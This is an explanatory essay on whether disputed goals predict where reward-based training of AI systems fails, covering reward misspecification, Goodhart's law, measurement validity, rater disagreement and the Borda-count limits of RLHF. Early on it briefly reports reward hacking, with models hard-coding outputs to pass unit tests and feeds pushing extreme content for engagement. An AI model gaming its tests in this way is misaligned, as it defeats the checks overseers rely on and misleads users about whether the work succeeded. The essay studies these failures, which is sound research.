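# Do contested goals predict where outcome-based training goes wrong?

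## What does the hypothesis claim?

Outcome-based training adjusts a system based on a score for its results, not the steps that led to them. AI developers use it to teach language models to write software, and social media companies use it to choose the news each person sees.

In the software case, a model writes a program on request. A computer then runs a test suite, a set of small checks that each give the program an input and compare its output with the right answer. If the program passes, the model gets a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make similar programs more likely. The news feed works similarly. It shows some stories, the company logs whether the person clicked and how long they stayed, and the algorithm shifts toward the choices that led to more clicks and longer visits.

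A program that sorts invoices and one that ranks a feed are mechanically similar, but people disagree more about what they want from the feed. Two programmers who need a list of invoices sorted by date will rarely disagree about what "sorted by date" means. A newspaper editor, an advertiser and a parent could read the logs of one feed, agree about every figure in them, and still disagree about whether the feed had worked well.

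The hypothesis is that how contested a goal is predicts where outcome-based training goes wrong. A goal is contested when informed people with a stake in it disagree about what counts as success, or about how to weigh its parts, even when they agree on the facts. The goal of a news feed is contested in this sense. Goals can be more or less contested, and being contested is different from being hard to measure, though the two often occur together.

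### Proxies and how they fail

Because a training algorithm has no direct access to anyone's goal, it works from a measured proxy, such as the share of tests passed or the minutes a person spends on a site. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish what the designer wants (the ideal specification), the proxy the designer builds in (the design specification) and what the system does (the revealed specification). In their example, the designer wants a robot to move a mug promptly without breaking anything. The robot gets a formula that encourages it to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place.

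Reward misspecification is a gap between the behavior a reward reinforces and the goal its designers meant it to express. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts these gaps by type. Suppose a traffic system should cut commuting time and also limit hard acceleration to reduce carbon emissions. A reward that counts both but gets their relative importance wrong is misweighted. A reward can also use the wrong quantities to capture the right concept, or measure the right quantities over too small an area. Misweighting is the most relevant type where goals are contested, because people who share a list of aims often disagree about how to weight them, and each side will then regard the other's reward as misweighted.

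Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while failing at the goal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives an example from each of the two tasks: language models that write hard-coded solutions to pass unit tests, and recommendation systems that promote emotionally extreme content to raise engagement. If a test checks that 7 plus 12 gives 19, a hard-coded program can pass by printing 19 without adding. This is possible because a test suite covers only some of what the programmer needs, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

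The feed is a less clear case because people dispute what it was supposed to do. Rudner and Toner count engagement-trained feeds as misspecified because disinformation and extremist content can be very engaging for some users. They write that the ideal would "presumably" be to maximize engagement without radicalizing anyone. That guess is close to what a platform company would want, but many people would leave engagement out of the ideal altogether.

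Optimization pressure is how hard a system, or the people working under a measure, push to raise the score. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which the gap between proxy and true quality widens as pressure grows, whatever the optimizer intends. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give two reasons in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, a scorer that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about a few outputs, and optimization concentrates on the outputs it scores much too high. Second, the system starts to produce outputs that were very rare in the data the scorer learned from, so the scorer's good record on that data is little assurance that it will score them accurately.

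### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The general idea is older than machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes." Most people know a later paraphrase, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The American social scientist Donald Campbell made the related point that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to track. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell arguably had the idea first.

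They also give the loose saying an exact definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four ways this can happen.

- **Regressional.** Let the proxy M equal the goal G plus random noise. Choosing the cases with the highest M then also chooses cases with lucky noise. If goal and noise are independent, bell-shaped and equally variable, half of any lead on the proxy is luck on average. No inexact measure escapes this.
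- **Extremal.** Selection pushes into territory where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal.** Someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link. A teacher who alters the grades raises the measure and teaches nobody anything.
- **Adversarial.** Other people with goals of their own exploit the measure. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people responded by breeding cobras.

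In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, the goal is a single function, G, belonging to a single regulator. The proxy fails even though nobody disagrees about G. Goodhart's law therefore already predicts trouble for test suites as well as for news feeds, and a hypothesis about contested goals has to add something to that prediction.

### Where the score comes from

Developers of language models have three main ways of supplying the score.

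In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score new answers. Training then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker supplies the score. The method works only where someone can check the output objectively, which is why Liu and colleagues consider RLHF still necessary for subjective tasks.

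To compute a rubric reward, a model scores an answer on each criterion in a written list. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum of these scores, r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where s(cₖ, x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x on criterion cₖ and wₖ is that criterion's weight.

Somebody has to choose those weights, and when the goal is contested, people may disagree mostly about what the weights should be. RLVR also requires such choices. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a developer who can check correctness must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they might also care about style or the length of the answer.

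Developers tend to use RLVR for tasks with a right answer and RLHF or rubrics for tasks without one, which makes the hypothesis harder to test. If failure rates differ in a raw comparison of contested and agreed tasks, the cause could be the contested goals or the use of learned or model-judged scores instead of mechanical checks.

### The misspecification claim

The hypothesis contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The misspecification claim is that rewards capture contested goals less accurately than uncontested ones. If this claim is right, then when two tasks are equally easy to measure and are under the same optimization pressure, the one with the more disputed goal should show a wider gap between reward and goal, and more reward hacking. Finding this pattern across several such pairs would be good evidence. So would a rise in failures on a single task as its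 goal became contested over the years, if its measure stayed the same.

The claim would be in doubt if agreed goals failed as often and as badly as contested ones under equal pressure, or if difficulty of measurement explained the failures, so that knowing how contested a goal was didn't improve the forecast. Contested goals might even fail less, because designers who know that people disagree may take more care over the reward than designers who think the goal is obvious.

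The hypothesis predicts something only if it counts just the failures that people on all sides recognize, or cases where the system misses the goal its own designers set. Otherwise it is true by definition, because when people disagree about a goal, someone can call any reward misspecified. If half the readers of a feed find it too left-wing and half find it too right-wing, that is weak evidence of anything beyond their original disagreement. It would be much stronger evidence of a failure if readers of every party would rather not have the feed.

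An idea close to this one already circulates among AI researchers. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and listed five properties that make the difference:

1. Everyone agrees what good solutions are (Wei's label for this is "objective truth").
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
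3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

Agreement comes first on Wei's list, ahead of the properties to do with speed and scale. But Wei's claim is about how easily AI can be trained on a task. On its own, it suggests that AI will make slow progress on contested tasks, which is hardly a danger. The misspecification claim is about cases where training goes ahead anyway. On a news feed, for example, clicks arrive within seconds and by the million, and a company can easily rank stories by them, so the feed has Wei's second, third and fifth properties. But people don't agree on what makes a story good, so nobody can say how closely clicks track quality. The company can still train on clicks, even if they measure the wrong thing,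 because virtually anything measurable can be optimized, as Wei remarks.

### The lock-in claim

The other claim is that optimizing for a contested goal entrenches one side's values. The end state, in which one set of values is dominant and hard to revise, is usually called value lock-in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) uses "lock-in" similarly, for ideas, values or beliefs that become dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle.

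Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned of "value-lock," an earlier version of the term, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Social movements change how people talk about an issue. Wikipedia's coverage of shootings of Black people, for instance, grew as the Black Lives Matter movement did. A language model trained on older text keeps the older and less inclusive understanding, and the cost of retraining makes it hard to keep up. Value-lock in this sense comes from outdated data and involves no reward, so it is more a precursor to the lock-in claim than an example of it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the idea on a more personal scale, with a model in which a trusted assistant holds its user to preferences it learned from that user in the past.

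Some writers use "lock-in" to mean something far larger. *What is Lock-In?*, an essay from Formation Research, collects several definitions. In the philosopher William MacAskill's, one ideology or value system takes control of part or all of the world and persists for an extremely long time. The record of feeds, school tests and court tools covers decades at most, so it can provide evidence on whether values became harder to revise, but very little about the far future.

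A system would support the lock-in claim if it started optimizing for one side's version of a goal and that version then became harder to dislodge. The system would also have to be what caused the losing side's decline, since people also change their minds when they hear a better argument. Evidence against the claim would include owners changing the reward whenever the politics change, or undisputed choices sticking just as firmly. The same Formation Research essay mentions the QWERTY keyboard, which survives although better layouts exist. No moral faction supports QWERTY, so if contested values persist only in the way that keyboard layouts do, ordinary inertia explains their persistence and contestedness has little to do with it.

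The two claims are independent, which matters in practice. A reward might express one party's goal perfectly, so that this party sees no misspecification, and entrench the goal more thoroughly as a result. A badly misspecified reward might embarrass its owners so quickly that they replace it within a month.

### Schools and courts

Nobody seems to have tested either claim across several fields at once. The evidence comes from one field at a time, and some of the richest comes from schools and courts, where no reinforcement learning takes place. When a government judges schools by test scores, officials attach money, jobs or reputations to the scores, and teachers and principals, rather than an algorithm, adjust to them. In courts, statisticians fit a prediction tool to old records of who was arrested again after release. A judge sees the tool's score before deciding on bail, but the tool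 gets no reward when a forecast turns out right.

In these cases, as with a news feed, a measured quantity stands in for a goal, and people act on the measure as though it were the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the same effects arise in algorithms and in human systems that rely on metrics. Rudner and Toner give an office example in which managers want employees to understand a topic, so they require everyone to attend a training session once a year. The employees sit through the session and mostly ignore it.

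The closer parallel to the court tools is another of their examples, Amazon's résumé-screening program. It was trained on the résumés of people the company had hired, and it learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's." The program copied a pattern in past decisions rather than maximizing a reward, but its proxy still diverged from its goal.

Schools can supply evidence on both claims and on reward hacking, because teachers are under pressure to raise scores and have the means to do it. Court tools involve much less of that pressure, and a defendant can do little to change a score based largely on past arrests. The courts can therefore provide evidence on whether a proxy misstated a contested goal and whether the choice then persisted, but little on what happens when someone tries hard to change the score.

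## How can a contested goal be told apart from one that is hard to measure?

Some goals are hard to measure even though everyone agrees on them. Nurses and parents all want a newborn to be free of pain, but the baby can't tell them how much something hurts. The right number of visas is contested even though a government can easily count the ones it issues, because people who accept the count still disagree about whether a lower number would be a success. Good teaching, fair bail decisions and good moral advice are probably both contested and hard to measure, so when a system judged on one of them fails, the failure alone doesn't show which property caused it.

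### Essentially contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) compared two arguments about a picture. If two people disagree about whether it is painted in oils or tempera, they still agree about what those words mean. If they argue about whether it is a work of art, they may agree about everything on the canvas but have different ideas of what "art" should cover.

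To show how reasonable people can disagree indefinitely, W. B. Gallie imagined a championship with no points and no official judges. The game is something like skittles, and the champions are whichever team plays it best. One team concentrates on the speed of its bowling and another on direction, though every bowler needs some of both. Their supporters can watch the same match, agree about what happened, and still each believe that their own team are the champions, because they disagree about how much speed and direction should count.

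Gallie gave seven conditions for a concept of this sort:

1. It credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
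6. All sides trace the concept to an original example whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that competition between the sides sustains or improves on the original achievement.

His real examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life, and he admitted that none fits perfectly. On democracy, some people care most about voters' power to remove a government, and others about whether every citizen has an equal chance of holding office. The third condition matters most for rewards, because where it holds, any fixed set of weights will look wrong to somebody.

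He also doubted the common assumption among moral philosophers that rational people who know exactly the same facts will agree about what is good. In one of his examples, someone calls a dead man a good husband. Someone else agrees that the man was faithful, sober and hard-working, but has reservations about calling him a good husband.

### Contested or only confused?

Gallie conceded that a muddled concept could also meet his first five conditions, so he added the last two. He raised the objection that the bowling teams are playing different games, one trying to bowl fast and the other to bowl straight, and that the argument would end if they stopped fighting over the word "champions." He replied that all the teams learned the game by imitating the same earlier team, and each claims to carry on that team's way of playing, so they are competing for one title.

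The philosophers Ernest Gellner and John Gray doubted that anyone could tell the two cases apart. Ruben (2010) explains in *W.B. Gallie and Essentially Contested Concepts* why the difficulty keeps coming back. If the two sides share a definition containing a word such as "proper" or "reasonable" and differ only about how to apply it, the concept is merely vague. Making it precise in two ways gives two concepts and leaves nothing to argue about.

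Ruben's solution is to treat these disputes as arguments about who has been faithful to a tradition. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, argues similarly. The Christian Right and the Christian Left in the United States can't settle their dispute by choosing new names, because both claim to be the heirs of Jesus and the Bible and are fighting over "the family silver." Evnine thinks such contests are endemic to traditions but not strictly essential to them. This fits the hypothesis, which allows a goal to become more or less contested over time.

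The reply works better for some goals than for others. Bowker and Atkinson (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, apply it to professionalism in medicine. An older school stresses doctors' autonomy and self-regulation, while a newer one stresses transparency and accountability to society, and both trace their views to the physician William Osler. A sharper definition can't settle which of these should be valued more. But news feeds have no founding example that all their critics revere, so "a good feed" may not meet the sixth condition.

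But this objection matters less for outcome-based training than it does in philosophy. Giving two ideas separate names settles an argument only if each side can use its own idea. People who want celebrity gossip and people who want election news can have different feeds, but a court tool that scores every defendant in a county has one set of weights, even if people use different words for their ideas of justice. The hypothesis therefore doesn't require that the ideas share an ancestor or that the dispute be endless. It requires that people weigh the parts of a goal differently even when they agree on the facts, and its clearest tests are cases where one reward has to serve all of them.

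### What it takes to measure a concept

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies the idea of contested concepts to computer systems. Many systems use properties that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. To measure such a property, designers have to choose things they can observe and assume some relationship between those things and the property. Even measuring height requires a few assumptions, such as whether shoes count, and sitting height may matter more than standing height for a wheelchair user.

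A good measure has to be reliable, meaning it gives much the same result twice if what it measures hasn't changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a formula based on his students' test results. Even without a theory of good teaching, we can see that something was wrong with the formula.

A measure also needs construct validity, meaning that it captures the intended concept. Jacobs and Wallach divide this into seven parts. One of their examples, software that picks patients for an extra-care program, illustrates most of them. The program was for the patients who would benefit most, and its designers assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. The software estimated needs by predicting how much each patient's care would cost.

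- Face validity is whether the results look plausible. It is plausible that sicker patients usually cost more.
- Content validity is whether the measure captures the whole concept and nothing else. Costs also depend on whether a patient can get care in the first place.
- Convergent validity is whether it agrees with established measures of the same thing.
- Discriminant validity is whether it avoids picking up something different. Only 18% of the patients that one such system selected were Black, a surprisingly low share given how much worse Black Americans' health is on average.
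- Predictive validity is whether it predicts related facts that went into neither the concept's definition nor the formula. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.
- Hypothesis validity is whether it bears out what researchers have good reason to believe, for instance that poorer people tend to have worse health.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. Here it widened the existing racial gap in health.

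Contestedness is an aspect of content validity. If people understand a concept in several conflicting ways, one measure is unlikely to capture it fully. In some traditions of measurement, a measure can be valid only if people agree on a single understanding of the concept. Jacobs and Wallach consider this impractical, and ask designers to state which understanding they have chosen. That makes it easier to tell a dispute about measurement, such as whether costs are a good guide to patients' needs, from a dispute about values, such as whether the neediest patients should come first.

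The patient software failed by its designers' own stated definition of benefit. A better measure of illness could have removed much of the problem without anyone changing their mind about who deserved help. Someone testing the hypothesis could still easily miscount the case as a failure on a contested goal, because health care is full of disputes about who should get what.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, sorts the ways an AI system can fail to serve people's values along three axes. The objectives axis is about how well the system's formal objective captures the true goal. The information axis is about how well people can observe and check what the system does. The principals axis is about whose goals count; in economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task. A goal that is hard to measure raises problems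 on the first two axes, and a contested goal raises problems on the third. A system can fail on the third axis alone if it pursues its owner's goal perfectly and in full view but harms people who don't share that goal.

Real cases often involve all three. Predictive policing software uses past arrests as a proxy for crime, but arrests partly reflect where the police already patrol. The neighborhoods the software affects most are the least able to get it corrected. LaCroix mentions AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a case where alignment was comparatively easy. AlphaFold had both a precise objective and few people with a direct stake in it, so we can't tell from its success which mattered more.

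### Four reasons why judges disagree

Researchers could estimate how contested a goal is by having people judge examples and counting how often they disagree, but the count needs careful interpretation. Suppose a woman's health is failing because she looks after her father, who has dementia. A chatbot advises her to move him into a care home, which he doesn't want. Several people judge whether this is good advice, and they disagree.

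Two people may rate the same answer differently because one was tired and pressed the wrong button. They may also have read the question differently, with one taking "good" to mean clearly written and the other taking it to mean right. Or they may disagree about the facts, because one believes that care homes shorten people's lives and the other doesn't. The goal is contested in the strict sense only if they agree on all of this and still differ, because one gives more weight to the father's wishes and the other to the daughter's health.

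Researchers who study labeled data use similar categories. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), Sandri and colleagues found in 2023 that subjectivity was a bigger source of disagreement about offensive language than sloppy work, ambiguity or missing information. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "Berlin decided." Berlin could be a place or a government, and clearer instructions would settle which. A person judging a message that contains a reclaimed slur needs to know who wrote it. But "subjectivity" is a broader term than contestedness. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) applies it to any label that depends on a judge's values, feelings or beliefs, and some of those beliefs may be about facts.

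This suggests asking the judges again, rewording the question, giving everyone the same information, and seeing how much disagreement remains. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tried part of this procedure. People labeled the logical relationship between pairs of sentences and explained their labels, then checked their own explanations and one another's. Much of what had looked like difference of opinion was error. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after removing labels that people rejected when checking their own work, and to 0.69 after the peer checks.

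Clearer instructions can also hide a real dispute. *Data Annotation as Measurement* lists better instructions and a refined labeling scheme as remedies for both subjectivity and ambiguity. An instruction to put the patient's wishes first would produce near-perfect agreement about the care home, but only because the person who wrote it had already taken a side. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labeling, similarly warns that higher agreement can mean either less noise or the loss of meaningful differences.

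### What agreement statistics can show

Suppose that 60 of 100 judges approve of the care-home advice and 40 don't, and that they all answer the same question again some months later. If each has a fixed view, nearly all will repeat their answer. If each answers at random, with a 60% chance of approving, the share who repeat will be about

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52,

or 52%. The first round looks the same either way, and only the second tells them apart.

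Real judges will probably fall somewhere in between. If 76% of judges repeated their answer, half of all the judges might have fixed views while the other half guessed, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76. Or each judge might lean toward one answer and give it about 86% of the time. Repeating the question once can't distinguish these cases, though it does rule out pure guesswork.

Many studies ask each question only once and report a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two judges for the amount they would reach by luck:

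κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Kappa is 1 if the judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. For example, if two judges each approve 60 of 100 answers, pₑ is 0.52. If they agree on 76 of the answers, kappa is 0.5.

A low kappa between judges can't establish that a goal is contested, because two people answering at random would get a kappa of about 0, and so would two people with firm but unrelated standards. Comparing each judge's answers with their own earlier ones would distinguish the two cases, since the random pair would still score about 0 while the firm pair would score close to 1. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) points out that kappa comes from an approach that treats disagreement as noise. Its formula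 doesn't distinguish a dispute from a mistake.

People can disagree consistently without disagreeing about values. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people rated the same pictures twice, five months apart. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with their own earlier ratings, against about 0.67 between different people. The differences were therefore partly stable, although the task was to recognize events in pictures and raised no moral question. According to *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), unclear instructions can cause systematic disagreement, just as a judge's settled opinions can, which is one likely reason for such patterns. Asking again is a good test for carelessness, but ruling out ambiguity and different beliefs about the facts requires the other steps. A raw disagreement rate, such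 as those from the people who compare chatbot answers for reward models, mixes all four sources.

### When several answers are acceptable

People who disagree about the best answer may still agree about which answers are acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for this in Malaysia. They collected subjects that Malaysians argue about online, such as religion, language and work, then had one AI model write prompts about them and three models answer each prompt. Twenty participants judged the answers to 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt. Participants could accept any number of the three answers and didn't have to choose a favorite.

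On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers each had majority support. A reward based only on the winner would have ignored an answer that most judges also accepted. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three judges accepted an answer that gave practical advice, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principle against career obligations. If the study had made each judge pick one answer, judges who accepted the same two could have appeared to disagree.

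The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A majority was only two of three judges, and the judges accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated (65%). If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. When Chua and colleagues counted only answers that all three judges accepted, the share of prompts with at least two fell to 21.5%, compared with about 18% under random acceptance. The judges probably weren't answering at random, since they wrote a reason for each rating, but the percentages can't confirm that.

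The sample is also small, and the researchers chose it for its range of ethnic groups and ages, not to represent the country. Some of the disagreement may not concern values. The researchers open with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Disagreement over the date might reflect a deep difference over national history, or just an unclear question.

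### Failures that people on different sides can recognize

The claim that contested goals predict misspecified rewards could be true by definition, even if contestedness were measured perfectly. Suppose half the public wants advice to give a father's wishes twice as much weight as his daughter's health, and the other half wants the reverse. At least half the public will then think that any reward used to train a model to give this advice is misspecified.

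LaCroix describes a related circular problem. Measuring how far a proxy falls short of a complicated goal requires a reliable measure of the goal, but anyone who had one could have used it to build a better proxy. He concludes that such measurement is impossible in principle for sufficiently complex objectives. That seems too strong, because a check that is too slow or expensive for everyday use can still be good enough to judge a sample afterward. In the patient software case, for example, researchers compared predicted costs with people's actual health.

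What the misspecification claim needs is a narrower idea of failure, and there are at least four yardsticks that could supply one.

Under the strictest test, a reward fails if every group would prefer the results of some available alternative. Say that left-wing readers rate their current feed 4 out of 10 and a chronological feed 6, while right-wing readers rate them 5 and 6. Both groups would be better off with the chronological feed, so the current feed's reward fails the test regardless of whose politics are correct. Surveys and experiments on social media can apply this test if they report results separately for people with different views.

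A looser yardstick is loss of average benefit. If the right-wing readers rated the chronological feed 4 instead of 6, they would be worse off with it, but the average across two equally large groups would still rise from 4.5 to 5. Feed experiments can also use this yardstick, as can studies of reward models that record each group's satisfaction. It requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, which is partly a question of values, and an average can hide serious harm to a few people.

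Researchers can also ask whether a system failed by its designers' own stated aim, as the patient software did. This approach suits schools, where officials say they want children to learn, and a second test can check whether higher scores on the official one reflect learning. It also suits court tools whose designers claim they predict a particular event, and programs that are supposed to work. It fails if designers state their aim so vaguely that nothing counts as missing it.

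The remaining yardstick is a large loss to a group with no say. LaCroix separates the "shareholders" in a system, who build, use or profit from it, from the "stakeholders" whom it affects, and expects the most serious failures where these are different people. Defendants rarely choose the tool that scores them, and children don't choose their tests, so researchers can apply this yardstick to the evidence from courts and schools. They can also apply it to studies of language models that serve people whose views the raters didn't share. But this yardstick comes closest to bringing the circularity back, because almost any decision on a contested question leaves somebody worse off, so researchers would have to decide what counts as a large loss before they looked at the results.

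A fair comparison applies the same test for failure to contested and agreed goals. If researchers counted losses to people who have no say when they studied courts but not when they studied software, they would find more failures in courts partly because they had looked harder. A test that counts only losses by everyone's standard would instead find too few failures on contested goals, because people who want different things from a system seldom all prefer the same replacement. Such a loss on a contested goal would be strong evidence of a bad reward, but finding none would be only weak evidence of a good one.

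## Why would disagreement about the goal make a reward worse?

A fair comparison could show that rewards for contested goals fail more often, but it wouldn't explain why. One possible reason is that pooling people's judgments can hide how much each person cares, and some of the resulting loss may be unavoidable for any method that learns from comparisons. A reward may also leave out part of the goal, or designers who expect criticism may choose to reward whatever is easy to count. Economists have also described how disagreement could limit the damage by weakening incentives. These mechanisms rest on different assumptions, and some would operate just as well if everyone agreed about the goal.

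### Losing track of how much people care

The standard way to train a reward model for RLHF assumes that each answer has one true score, and that the chance of someone choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. These assumptions fit poorly when people want different things.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when the method pools such people's choices. They proved that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons that it wins:

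BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ_b p(a, b)

Here A is the set of possible answers, |A| is the number of them, and p(a, b) is the probability that a random person prefers a to b. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between random pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

One example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training on their answers makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority benefits slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

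Suppose that 80% of users gain 1 from the other content and nothing from the aid information, while 20% gain 10 from the aid information and nothing from the other content. The other content wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher score. But its average benefit is only 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, less than half the aid information's 0.2 × 10 = 2.0.

Now suppose everyone gains 1 from the content they prefer. The comparisons still come out at 80 to 20, but the average benefits are now 0.8 and 0.2, so the majority's choice is the right one. Users disagree as much as before, so disagreement alone is not enough to make the reward worse. In this example, the reward gets worse only if the minority also cares much more than the majority.

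Both versions produce the same data, so comparisons alone aren't enough to distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit. They also found that pooling does no harm if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved pattern for every answer. The reward model then ranks answers by average benefit. Random slips meet this condition, but the value of the Pell Grant information doesn't, because it varies much more from student to student than the value of the other content.

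With three or more answers, the Borda count can give one answer a higher reward than another that most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people rank answer A first, B second and C last, while 40% rank B first, C second and A last. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so it averages 60%. B wins only 40% of its comparisons with A but all of its comparisons with C, so it averages 70% and gets the higher reward. This would happen even if A had the highest average benefit.

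If A's supporters all falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would come first. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF inherits this problem. People who agree about the goal don't have this reason to lie.

Ignoring how strongly people feel isn't always a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A reward that gave full weight to strength of feeling would favor fanatics as well as students who need a grant.

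The college example also doesn't clearly involve a contested goal. Rich and poor students need different information, but they might well agree that a good chatbot tells poor students about grants. If the company recorded each student's income, the reward model could learn to score answers differently for the two groups, and much of the problem would go away. The Borda theorem applies to anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs. That includes differences in values, but also in needs, passing moods and readings of the instructions.

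### How much loss is unavoidable?

Real choices do contain some information about intensity, because people who hardly care choose almost at random. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how far this helps. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, written u(x) for answer x. The probability that the user chooses x over y is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

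The number β measures how closely people's choices follow their preferences. If β were 0, every choice would be a coin toss. At β = 5, a user picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, but picks the better of two answers only about 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1.

The distortion of a training method is the best average utility that any model could have achieved, divided by the average utility of the model that the method produces. A distortion of 1 means the method does as well as possible, and a distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues judge each method by its worst case, the population of users on which its distortion is highest, however unusual that population is.

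They proved that if each user supplies a single comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5 the limit is about 2.5, so for every method there is some population that would get only about 40% of the achievable benefit. If each user supplies two or more comparisons, the same limit applies to RLHF and many other methods, but an elaborate method might avoid it by using the pattern of each user's choices.

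The proof uses a population rather like the college applicants. Suppose that 20% of users get 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. At β = 5, the minority chooses the special answer 99.3% of the time. The majority, who barely care, still choose it about 38% of the time. Overall it wins

0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50,

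or half of its comparisons. The other answers are all equally good, so they win half of their comparisons with one another too. All the data look like coin tosses, and nothing in them picks out the special answer. Yet its average utility is 0.2 and that of every other answer is 0.08, which is 2.5 times lower.

If all users had the same utilities, enough of these noisy comparisons would reveal them, and the distortion would be 1. The comparisons are equally noisy whether or not users agree, so the extra loss must come from the differences between users. This makes the distortion bound the best theoretical support for the misspecification claim, though users might differ in their needs rather than their values.

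RLHF's worst case is worse than the bound. When nothing holds the model close to its starting point, RLHF's worst case at β = 5 is between 2.5 and about 6.4, and for large β it is at least roughly twice the minimum. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum exactly. It treats training as a game between two players instead of giving each answer a single score. Each player chooses a mixture of answers and wins when people prefer their answer to the other player's. The method looks for a mixture that no rival mixture can beat on average. The mixture with the highest average utility is one of the possible rivals, so the result's average utility can't be too far below it.

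The difference grows when training has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does. The limit for Nash learning stays the same, but RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β. For example, almost every comparison might involve a popular answer, c, that the model can hardly ever produce without straying too far from its starting point. That leaves a, which most people like a little, and b, which only a tiny minority likes at all. Both lose to c nearly every time, but the minority's votes can give b slightly more wins against c than a gets. The reward for b is then higher, even though a is far better on average. This example requires the answers to appear in the comparisons in very different proportions from those the starting model would produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the proportions match.

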